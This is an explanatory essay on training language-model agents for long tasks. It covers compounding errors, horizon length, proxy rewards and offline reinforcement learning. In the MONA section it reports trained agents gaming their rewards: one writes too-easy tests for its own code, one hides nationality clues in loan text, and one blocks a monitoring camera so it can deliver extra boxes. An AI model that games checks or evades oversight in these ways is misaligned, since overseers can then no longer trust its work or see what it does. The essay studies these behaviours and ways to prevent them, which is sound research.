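In practice, agents can repair errors. If an agent with 99% reliability notices and fixes nine errors in ten, it gets as far as one with 99.9%. Many steps also do no lasting harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

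Errors are also correlated. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine projects in ten, but misreads the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong there. It gets 99% of steps right on average, so the formula predicts it will complete 0.7% of 500-step projects, but it completes 90%. Correlation can also hurt if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning to look for that second kind of correlation. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

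All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had the right total in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above half until turn 69. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of mistakes.

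Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. One possible reason is that the training rewards success rather than likely continuations of the text. Another is that these models did not refer back to their old answers, and deleting those answers from the record helped the other models.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula means about one error in 10,000 additions. R1's training consisted largely of mathematics and programming problems, so its improvement on this task is evidence of transfer. But adding numbers is much simpler than running a shop, and Sinha and colleagues describe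 success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Changing only the length of a task

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether length alone makes training harder, using puzzles with the same rules and kinds of reasoning but different numbers of actions. A Sudoku puzzle with more empty cells, for example, takes more moves, even if every move uses the same kind of deduction. According to *horizon length*, LabIndex's short note on the study, the main model was the small Qwen3-1.7B, and the other tasks were Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

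WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that training became unstable and performance collapsed when the model trained on puzzles with about 20 to 30 empty cells and filled one cell at a time. Shorter puzzles caused less trouble. Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment. A model that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time would complete 35% of ten-cell puzzles but only 4% of thirty-cell ones. About half of all groups of 16 attempts at the longer puzzle would then contain no success.

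They tried two ways to shorten the horizon:

- **Larger actions.** The model could fill several cells in one turn. Letting it choose how many worked better than fixing the number.
- **Subgoals.** The model received a reward for completing part of the puzzle, such as one 3×3 block, so a later mistake did not cancel the credit for earlier work.

Both made training more stable and improved the results. LabIndex also reports that training eventually collapsed when the experimenters lengthened the horizon again, which supports the view that length was the cause.

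A model that fills several cells in one turn must still get every cell right. If three cells in one turn are each correct 90% of the time, the whole action is correct only 73% of the time, and the chance of completing the puzzle is the same as when the model fills one cell at a time. The benefit of larger actions must come from something else, such as shorter records or the model choosing related cells together.

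Models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve puzzles with 45. This is roughly what the formula predicts if reliability per step stays the same. A model that fills each cell correctly 99% of the time would complete 74% of puzzles with 30 empty cells and 64% of those with 45. The models' skill did not transfer to puzzles that required a solving technique absent from training.

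### When reliability falls on longer tasks

Sudoku may be an unusually favourable case. After 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells has 30 left, a length the model has practised. The board also shows everything the model needs to know. A shop does not return to its first-month state by the third month, and the agent running it has to keep track of old orders and promises.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much weaker transfer on workflows in which files accumulate. After supervised training on four-step tasks, a model completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Even with a correct record of the earlier work, its per-step accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8% in eight-step tasks and 50.4% in sixteen-step ones. Four steps at 68.8% give a success rate of 22%, close to the observed 25%. The formula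 therefore worked for eight-step tasks, but only with the accuracy measured on those tasks rather than on shorter ones. Training directly on longer tasks improved performance on them.

Reinforcement learning may not be enough for models trained on short tasks to succeed at longer ones. Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find shortest paths. The models handled unfamiliar maps well but consistently failed on longer routes. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not increase the length of route they could handle.

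Developers can instead lengthen tasks gradually, as Liu and colleagues did with their staged time limits. *h1* (2025) chains short problems together and trains on progressively longer chains. It proves, in a simplified model of such tasks, that starting at full length requires batches that grow exponentially with the number of steps, while gradual lengthening avoids this. But the proof assumes that practice on shorter chains cannot improve the part of a model's accuracy that is specific to longer ones, so the agent must still do some of its training at full length, where each attempt takes longest.

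Shorter step limits do not always produce better agents, even when the attempts use few resources. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The 20-step agents learned more slowly at first because of noisy credit assignment, but later learned more robust policies. They did better on a complex content-management site that needed exploration, but the limit made little difference on a simpler discussion forum.

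### Fewer decisions or fewer days

Larger actions reduce the number of decisions in an episode, but not necessarily its duration. Suppose a program reorders the shop's stock and sets its prices, and the agent only adjusts the program's rules once a week. The horizon falls from 910 decisions to 13, but the episode still lasts 91 days.

Subgoals save calendar time only if the developer can run and grade the parts separately. Training the shop's agent on single weeks instead of a full quarter would make each episode one-thirteenth as long. But an agent rewarded only for one week's profit has no reason to order stock for the next, so it would do badly over the quarter. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs cases in which good short policies do not combine into a good long one, even with unlimited data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*,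 however, identified long horizons as the main obstacle to learning on some large sets of logged data. The shop's owner could add the value of the remaining stock and customer goodwill to the weekly reward, but would first have to determine that value.

### Learning from few tasks

There is stronger evidence for transfer between different tasks of similar length. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, the simulated collection of everyday apps, using only 24 scenarios with up to three variants each. A typical AppWorld task is to find out from text messages how much the user owes two friends and pay them. The model attempted each task six times, with up to 40 interactions per attempt, and its reward was the share of automatic checks it passed.

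The model then outperformed OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points on tasks it had not seen. The harder of the two test sets required more complex sequences of actions and included apps absent from training. Some habits the model learned would help in almost any app. It consulted the documentation about 60% more often, used words such as "assuming" about 30 times less often, and gave up after a failed request about a third as often.

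Training on a small number of tasks can still take many attempts. Pu and colleagues ran 2,880 attempts at each of their AppWorld tasks. A hospital or a shop may need only a few kinds of case, which helps because designing tasks and their checks is expensive, but the agent would still need thousands of attempts at them.

### Training without resets

AppWorld restores a clean state before every task, whereas an assistant at work inherits the files, messages and mistakes of the previous week. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026), as described in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), studied this difference by joining tasks from two benchmarks into sequences. One benchmark, GAIA2, simulates apps such as email and calendars, with new messages arriving while the agent works. The other, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of programming tasks. Agents that did well on separate tasks became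 noticeably less reliable when their history carried over. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences improved reliability, and the improvement transferred to kinds of task that the agents had not trained on.

Work left over from an earlier agent can by itself cause a large drop in success rate. *SWE-Residual* (2026) kept the requests, tests and budgets the same but had coding agents start from the state an earlier agent left behind. The success rate of one model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, fell from 51.1% to 30.6% on DeepSWE tasks and from 33.3% to 12.7% on Terminal-Bench tasks.

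*CRONOS* (2026) compares the two kinds of training more directly, using robot-control models that had to perform four manipulation tasks in a row. Policies trained with and without regular resets did about equally well on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained without regular resets and 26% when trained with them. By the fourth, its success rate was nearly twice as high when trained without them. This advantage, which tests on single tasks would not have shown, also appeared on sequences that the policies had not practised.

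Agents can also benefit from their work on earlier tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their state between related tasks with agents that started each task afresh. After a quarter of the allotted time, the agents that kept their state led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Keeping the state therefore mostly saved time, which would matter more if every experiment took a day.

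### Abilities that may need long tasks

Some abilities may hardly be needed in short tasks. Suppose the shop loses 1% of its sales each week to a new competitor. Ordinary variation hides the loss in any single week, but by the end of the quarter sales are down by about 12%. An agent that has only practised on single weeks has never been rewarded for noticing such a decline. It has also never had to keep a promise to a supplier after a cheaper offer arrived two months later. Short training tasks usually come with a goal, so they also offer little practice in deciding what is worth doing.

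Experiments show that an agent's behaviour depends on the length of the trajectories it was trained on and on how far it is into a session. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on recorded trajectories of different lengths. Models trained on the shortest trajectories gave up too early, while those trained on trajectories four times as long recovered better from setbacks but sometimes kept correcting a working script until it broke. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. They relied increasingly on their previous work, which may make early mistakes harder to catch.

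Despite these results, an agent may not need months of real experience, because a simulation can fit many decisions into a short time. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. A simulated shop could likewise compress a quarter into hours and let the agent practise noticing a decline. Whether the skill worked in a real shop would depend on how closely the simulated decline resembled real ones.

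A proper test would compare two copies of one model trained on the same total number of decisions, one on single weeks only and the other partly on full quarters. Both would then run new quarters that included a slow fall in demand, a promise due in week ten and a problem more important than the assigned work. The experimenters would score the three abilities separately and repeat the comparison at several lengths, because success with puzzles 1.5 times as long is weak evidence of success with tasks 13 times as long.

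*CRONOS* and the work of Froger and colleagues come closest to making this comparison, but they concern sequences of fairly short tasks. No published experiment appears to have made it over weeks or months of real time. Training on full quarters in a real shop would take years, so the first such test will almost certainly be in a simulator.

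## Early measures in place of slow outcomes

If the first two weeks of a quarter predicted how the rest would go, the owner could reward the shop's agent after two weeks instead of thirteen, and the agent could learn faster. A proxy reward is an early or cheap measure used in place of the outcome that matters. In the time formula, L becomes the wait for the proxy. However, the agent may learn to improve the proxy without improving the profit.

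### Predicting a long-term effect

Economists face a similar wait when they evaluate social programmes whose benefits take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs an experiment that is too recent to have long-term results, and older records that contain both short-term and long-term ones:

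1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from the short-term measures S and background facts X. This prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average index from the treated group's. The difference estimates the long-term effect.

Suppose the shop's owner offers free delivery to a random half of new customers and wants to know how this affects their spending over a year. In past records, customers spent €80 more over the year for each extra order they placed in the first month. If the offer raises first-month orders from 1.0 to 1.25 per customer, the index predicts that it will raise spending over the year by €20 per customer. The owner has this estimate after one month instead of waiting twelve for the actual result.

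Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised job-assistance programme in California, which the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog describes as helping welfare recipients find work. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller. Matching that precision without the index would take about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the long-term outcome that is unrelated to the treatment. A reward based on such a prediction could therefore be both earlier and less noisy than the outcome itself. For example, the shop's first two weeks of orders would not reflect roadworks that start in week ten.

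Six quarters is still a long wait for reinforcement learning. Fifty successive updates would take 75 years, compared with 450 years if each update required the nine-year result.

### How the prediction fails

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must relate to the final outcome in the older records as they would in the experiment. The most demanding assumption, surrogacy, is that once the early measures and background facts are known, knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome. Roughly, the treatment must affect the outcome only through what the early measures capture.

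Free delivery could easily break this condition. If customers only order in January what they would have bought in February, first-month orders rise and the index predicts an extra €20, but yearly spending does not increase. Adding early measures, such as the size of each order, can help by capturing more of the ways the offer affects spending.

Using more measures does not necessarily solve hidden common causes. Large families may order often in the first month and also spend more over the year. An offer that produces an extra order does not change family size, so the €80 per order overstates the offer's effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can even give the prediction the wrong sign. Short-term engagement then rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate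 paradox.

Instead of a full index, companies often use an "autosurrogate", which takes the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of its long-run effect (*Evaluating for the long term*, 2026, a study of industry practice). Short-run revenue alone can be a poor guide, as it was in an experiment with discounts for subscribers of the *Boston Globe* (*Targeting for long-term outcomes*, 2020). A policy that chose discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. A likely reason is that a discount costs money immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays. In the same study, a surrogate index gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

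### Updating beliefs as evidence arrives

A surrogate index usually gives one prediction at a fixed date, but a learning system can revise its prediction every day. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward was the number of days on which a listener played a show during the 60 days after discovering it, so a system that waited for the full result would learn nothing about a new show for two months.

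Each recommendation is a single decision, so the problem is a bandit with a delayed reward. The algorithm works as follows:

1. From older shows with complete 60-day histories, estimate how listening on different days varies and how closely the days are correlated.
2. Give each new show a starting belief about its average listening on each of the 60 days, with a measure of uncertainty.
3. Every day, update these beliefs from whatever part of each listener's history is available.
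4. For each recommendation, draw one possible value for every show from the current beliefs and recommend the show with the highest draw.

The last step is Thompson sampling. The system sometimes draws a high value for a show with uncertain prospects and so tries it, but it rarely draws one for a show that is almost certainly poor.

Suppose new shows average 8 active days per listener, with a standard deviation of 4 between shows, and that listening in the first ten days has a correlation of 0.8 with the final figure. If a show's early listening is one standard deviation above average, its expected total rises to 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 days, and the standard deviation around that estimate falls to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 days. Assuming normal distributions, the first ten days give about 0.74 bits of information about the show's long-term value, 50 days before the reward arrives. Zhang and colleagues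 call this amount of information the value of progressive feedback, and they proved that the higher it is, the less reward their algorithm loses while it learns.

They compared several versions in a simulation built from the real histories of 200 shows. The only version that did not clearly learn to make better choices over time used a simple proxy, whether the listener returned the day after discovering the show. A version that waited for complete rewards did about as badly as the proxy version for the first 60 days and then improved. The version with daily updates did only slightly worse than a hypothetical version that saw every outcome immediately.

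When the team replaced the learned starting beliefs with uninformative ones, the algorithm did no better than the version that waited. Early evidence was useful because Spotify had already tracked many other shows for 60 days. A hospital with a new treatment, or a shop with only a few quarters of records, would have much less past data to learn from.

Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. The control group's recommender already optimized for 60-day listening but could learn only from complete histories. The other group's recommender also learned from partial histories. The table gives the change per recommendation shown to users.

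| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shows discovered | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | more than +50% | +7% |
| Minutes listened over 60 days | more than +50% | more than +10% |

The new system showed recent podcasts about as often as before but chose better ones. Spotify later extended the method to all users. The deployed version ranked shows by their expected value and did no deliberate exploration, so the test supports using partial evidence rather than the whole algorithm. Sixty days of listening is also a proxy for whether people are glad they found a show.

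### Grading open-ended work against a rubric

A legal memo or a research report may have no early number that predicts its value. Developers can instead have a language model grade the work as soon as it is finished, using a rubric, which is a list of requirements with weights. The reward is the weighted share of requirements that the work meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

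Here each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the judge finds that the work meets the requirement and 0 if not. Suppose a memo should cite the controlling case (weight 5), state the filing deadline (3) and make a clear recommendation (2). A memo that omits only the deadline earns 0.7. This score gives more information than a pass or fail, and it can be computed before the client's case reaches court.

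The paper-replication model *KLong* gained about 7 points on PaperBench from reinforcement learning with this kind of reward. The rubric could be detailed because the original paper showed what a successful replication should contain. Nobody can write such a detailed rubric for a discovery that hasn't been made yet. The judge then has to decide whether an idea is promising, which requires much more than checking whether a file contains the right experiment.

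### Whether models can judge research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

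Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test kept only these preferences, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

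The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most others were near chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of agents, so this kind of judgement does not seem to come automatically with general ability. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the lowest, about 41%, could be due to chance rather than a preference for bad proposals.

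A reward from such a judge would give a research agent very little information. When two proposals are equally likely to be the better one, a verdict from the model, which is right 60% of the time, provides about 0.03 bits, while one from the researchers, who are right 77% of the time, provides 0.22. The developer would need more than seven times as many comparisons from the model as from the researchers to learn the same amount. This alone might be acceptable, because model verdicts are cheap.

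However, more comparisons would not correct a consistent bias. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same conditions, it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The group-relative method also compares answers to the same question. Eighteen pairs are a small sample, but training on such verdicts could teach an agent to echo the question instead of finding a better project. Hiding the question from the judges raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

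Human preferences are also an early measure, because nobody carried out the proposals. Many of the researchers' disagreements were about whether a technique would work or what makes a project valuable. A commenter on LessWrong also objected that people in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. The gap between 60% and 77% might change if both the people and the models had more time. But even a judge that matched the researchers perfectly would reward proposals that experts like after ten minutes, whether or not those proposals would succeed.

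Developers can also check a model's proposals against later events. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This method lets developers test proposals against a year of real research without waiting a year, although it favours ideas that people also had. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly took its labels from reviewers' scores for the soundness of 1,099 machine-learning projects submitted to a conference. These reviewers had at least seen the completed papers.

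Models do much better when results can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate program ran them. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models that judge written proposals poorly may therefore still choose experiments well, which suggests that developers should use measured results where they can. Measured results take longer to obtain, however. One run in *TasteVal* could last five days, and 50 successive updates at that pace would take 250 days.

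### Why optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

A proxy that is accurate on ordinary work can become misleading when an agent trains on it, partly because selecting high-scoring attempts also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality of an attempt plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 attempts will score about 2.5 points above average, but half of that will be error. With 1,000 attempts, the highest-scoring one will score about 4.6 points above average but be only about 2.3 points better. The gap between score and true quality grows with the number of attempts, although in this simple case quality still improves.

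Training can do more damage than selection, because it changes what the agent produces. If confident language raises the score, each update makes confident language more common, and the agent may eventually produce little else. The judge's accuracy on the original attempts is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

The surrogate index has the same weakness. In the shop's old records, early orders predicted yearly spending, but nobody was pressing those customers to order early. An agent rewarded for early orders would search for whatever produces them, including discounts that bring purchases forward and countdown clocks that annoy people. Surrogacy is most likely to fail for these actions. An experiment on one offer cannot show that the index is valid for the hundreds of new offers an agent might try.

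Developers can limit the damage by continuing to collect real outcomes and comparing them with the predictions, but this check is slow. If the shop updates its agent every two weeks, it will make six updates before the first quarter ends, and that quarter's result will mostly reflect policies no longer in use. The owner could pause after a few updates until the real results arrive, but each pause loses some of the time the proxy saved.

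### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Waiting for later results also risks multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an early action to make a later reward easier to get without doing better work. For example, the shop's agent might set its own monthly sales target and earn a reward for beating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the decision to set a low target with the reward that follows, so the agent would learn to set low targets.

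Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For each step:

1. The agent acts and receives any immediate reward, r_I.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, estimates how much the action has improved future prospects. This estimate is the approval, r_A.
3. The update treats r_I + r_A as the whole return for that action and ignores all later rewards.

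In the notation of the policy gradient, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (r_I + r_A − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero and adding the approval to the reward. If the agent spends €500 on stock and the overseer expects it to bring in €700, the action gets a reward of +200 immediately, even though the sales are weeks away. When the agent sets a low sales target, it gets no reward for the bonus this will later make possible, unless the overseer approves of low targets.

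Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it kept writing useful tests, and its programs were better. In the second, the model removed the applicant's nationality from loan applications and then decided on them, with rewards based on biased past decisions. Ordinary training taught it to hide clues to the nationality in the text, while MONA did not. In the third, an agent on a grid pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. It was supposed to deliver only one box, but ordinary training taught it to block the camera and deliver more. The agent trained with MONA behaved as intended.

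The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they are a limited guide to projects with hundreds of steps. Besides its safety advantage, however, the method helps with slow tasks because the overseer scores each step separately and feedback arrives as soon as a step has been judged. This avoids the long wait for an outcome and most of the credit-assignment problem.

The drawback is that the agent's foresight depends on the overseer's. An agent trained on real results might discover a strategy that looks bad at first but pays off months later. MONA would discourage that strategy unless the overseer recognised its value. The agent can also still exploit errors in a single judgement, for instance by making a poor step look promising. Farquhar and colleagues accept this risk because they consider single-step hacking easier to address. In research, the overseer would need the kind of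 judgement tested in *TASTE*, where models did little better than chance.

Letting the overseer learn from results would improve its forecasts but could also bring back the original problem. An overseer trained to predict the monthly bonus would learn that low targets lead to bonuses and would start to approve low targets. A developer can instead choose how far ahead the agent optimises. The shop's agent could learn from actual profit within each week and from the owner's approval for any later effects. A longer window leaves the owner less to foresee but gives the agent more opportunity to exploit the reward.

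## Learning from logged decisions without new trials

Offline reinforcement learning trains on records of past decisions, so a business that has run for years can use results it already has. If the shop has kept its books for ten years, it can train on 40 complete quarters of orders, prices and profits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that inherits a decade of transaction logs. The training program can go through the same records thousands of times, so the length of an episode no longer limits the number of updates. However, the records contain only the results of decisions that somebody actually made.

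### How a rare action gets overrated

Many offline methods learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The standard update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there.

Suppose the shop's log contains 1,000 mornings with the same stock, on which the manager sold bread at one of three prices.

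| Price | Mornings in the log | Average return in the log | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 700 | €100 | €100 |
| 10% off | 298 | €104 | €104 |
| Half price | 2 | €150 | €40 |

Both half-price mornings happened to fall just before a street festival. The learned values match the averages in the log, so the policy picks half price every time and earns €64 less than it would at 10% off. An agent learning in the live shop would switch to 10% off after two more half-price mornings with typical results, which would bring the half-price average down to €95. An agent learning only from the log gets no new results, so it keeps choosing half price.

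The error also spreads, because the update values this state at €150 instead of €104, which makes every action that leads to it look about €46 better than it is. A neural network increases the error because it estimates values for prices that nobody has tried, and the maximum selects the estimates that are too high.

This problem, in which the learned policy chooses actions and reaches states that are rare or absent in its training data, is called distribution shift. Rawat describes an experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues in which standard algorithms trained on a fixed log did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the log, and the gap widened as the log grew.

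### Staying near the logged actions

The most direct remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the log. For actions that are numbers, such as prices, the training program can maximise

Q(s, π(s)) − α · (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy's action, a is the logged one and α is the strength of the penalty. For a list of separate options, batch-constrained Q-learning first estimates how often the behaviour policy took each action, b(a | s). It then allows only actions with

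b(a | s) ≥ τ · (the highest b in that state)

With τ = 0.1, a bread price is allowed only if it was used on at least 7% of the logged mornings, which rules out half price but keeps 10% off. The update also takes its maximum over only the allowed prices, so the lucky €150 does not affect other value estimates.

This approach needs a log in which good actions are fairly common in each state. It cannot find an action that the manager never took, however many records there are, and it discards rare but excellent actions.

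### Pessimistic values

Another remedy allows rare actions but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from their values:

Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

In the simplest version, Γ is a constant c divided by the square root of the number of times the action appears in the log. With c = 80, the bread values become €97.0 for the usual price, €99.4 for 10% off and €93.4 for half price, so the policy correctly picks 10% off. With c = 40, the policy still picks half price, which has a value of €121.7.

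Counting fails when states hardly ever repeat. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds the penalty into training instead. It minimises, on average over the log,

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · [Q(s, a) − target]²

where a is the logged action, the sum is over all actions a′, and the target comes from the usual update. The logarithm depends mostly on the highest values in the state, so minimising it pushes those down. The term after it pushes the logged actions back up. Half price has the highest value but appears on only 0.2% of mornings, so it gets a strong push down and almost none up. Under certain conditions, including slow changes to the policy, the method provably does not overestimate the policy's value. As Rawat points out, this holds for the average over the policy's actions, not for each action separately.

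The log only has to cover the situations and actions that a good policy would use. Theorists measure this coverage by dividing how often the best policy would reach each situation and action by how often the log contains it. If the best policy would always offer 10% off, the ratio on these mornings is 1/0.298, or about 3.4. The number of records needed grows in proportion to the largest such ratio. If the log never contains a necessary action, the ratio is infinite and no algorithm is guaranteed to improve on the behaviour policy. Rawat also cites a proof that, for some tasks, the number of records needed doubles with every extra decision unless the log covers every reachable state.

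Too much pessimism makes the policy ignore good actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour in the logs of two simulated walking robots. Conservative Q-learning performed worse as the random share rose, because the expert's actions made up less of the log and the method favoured them less.

### Learning only from actions in the data

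Implicit Q-learning never asks for the value of an action outside the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum with a state value, V(s), that lies close to the value of the better logged actions. The method has three parts, whose formulas *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out together:

1. Fit V(s) by minimising w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² over the logged actions. The weight w is τ when V is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high.
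2. Move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · V(s′).
3. Train the policy to copy the logged actions, giving each one the weight exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, which is €101.3 for the bread. With τ = 0.9, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when V is too low as when it is too high, so V rises to €103.4, close to the value of 10% off. The two lucky mornings barely affect V at this setting, but with τ = 0.999 they raise it to €133.7.

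So the good actions can be a minority in the log, as long as there are enough of them to average out luck. The method is still sensitive to its settings. In the bread example, the policy picks half price 0.5% of the time with a β of 0.02 and about 20% of the time with a β of 0.1. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ cut the total return by 16.2%, and that each of four other changes to the implementation cut it by 14% to 17%.

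### Predicting actions from a desired return

The Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action in a trajectory instead of learning values. It treats the trajectory as a sequence, with the return still to come placed before each state and action. To use it, the operator sets a high target return, carries out the predicted action, subtracts the reward received from the target and repeats. Rawat reports an average score of 74.7 on a set of simulated movement tasks, compared with 54.2 for conservative Q-learning and 47.7 for copying the logged actions. A much smaller network that used the same idea did about as well on most of the tasks.

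The model needs complete trajectories with their returns, including some returns as high as the one it will be asked for. It also needs results that depend mainly on decisions rather than luck. Suppose a huge order of umbrellas earns €20,000 in one quarter out of ten and loses €5,000 in the others, while a normal order always earns €10,000. In the log, only the umbrella order ever earned €20,000, so a model asked for that return will order umbrellas, although they lose €2,500 on average.

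### When a log allows better results than copying

A policy can do better than anyone in the log if the log contains good fragments it can join. Suppose that in one quarter the manager buys stock cheaply and reaches week six with full shelves and €6,000 of profit, then sets bad prices and earns only €2,000 more. In another quarter the manager overpays for stock and reaches week six with full shelves but only €1,000 of profit, then sets good prices and earns €7,000 more. Both quarters end at €8,000, so an agent that copied either one would also earn €8,000.

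A method that learns values can combine the two quarters. The first reached week six with full shelves and €6,000 already earned, and the second shows that full shelves in week six can lead to another €7,000. The update carries that €7,000 back to the cheap purchases, giving an expected total of €13,000. A Decision Transformer has no example of a quarter that earned €13,000, so conditioning it on that total may not produce the right combination.

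Joining fragments works only if the state where they meet is really the same in both. If the good prices worked only because a competitor had closed that month, and the closure isn't in the records, the combined plan will do worse than expected. When all the records come from one consistently good expert, joining fragments gains little, and copying the expert, which a later section covers, is simpler.

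### What a billion logged decisions could not fix

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, by Park and colleagues, tested how well offline methods handle long tasks when data is plentiful. A simulated robot had to arrange eight cubes, solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 light-switching buttons, or walk through a large maze. Scripted controllers produced the logs by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons and walking to random places. These scripts did not target the test goals, so a policy usually had to join fragments of logged behavior to succeed. The logs ranged from 1 million transitions (single actions and their immediate results), a common size in earlier research, to 1 billion.

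The table gives success rates in percent with a billion transitions.

| Method | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Staying near logged actions | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Staying near logged actions, multi-step targets | 71 | 36 | 0 |
| Copying with subgoals | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA (multi-step targets and subgoals) | 96 | 71 | 21 |

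The standard methods still performed poorly with more data. On the 20-button puzzle, implicit Q-learning succeeded 20% of the time with 10 million transitions and 19% with a billion. It almost always reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four. Park and colleagues also tried networks up to 35 times as large, longer training and several other changes, but none of these helped on every task. The same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the logs were adequate.

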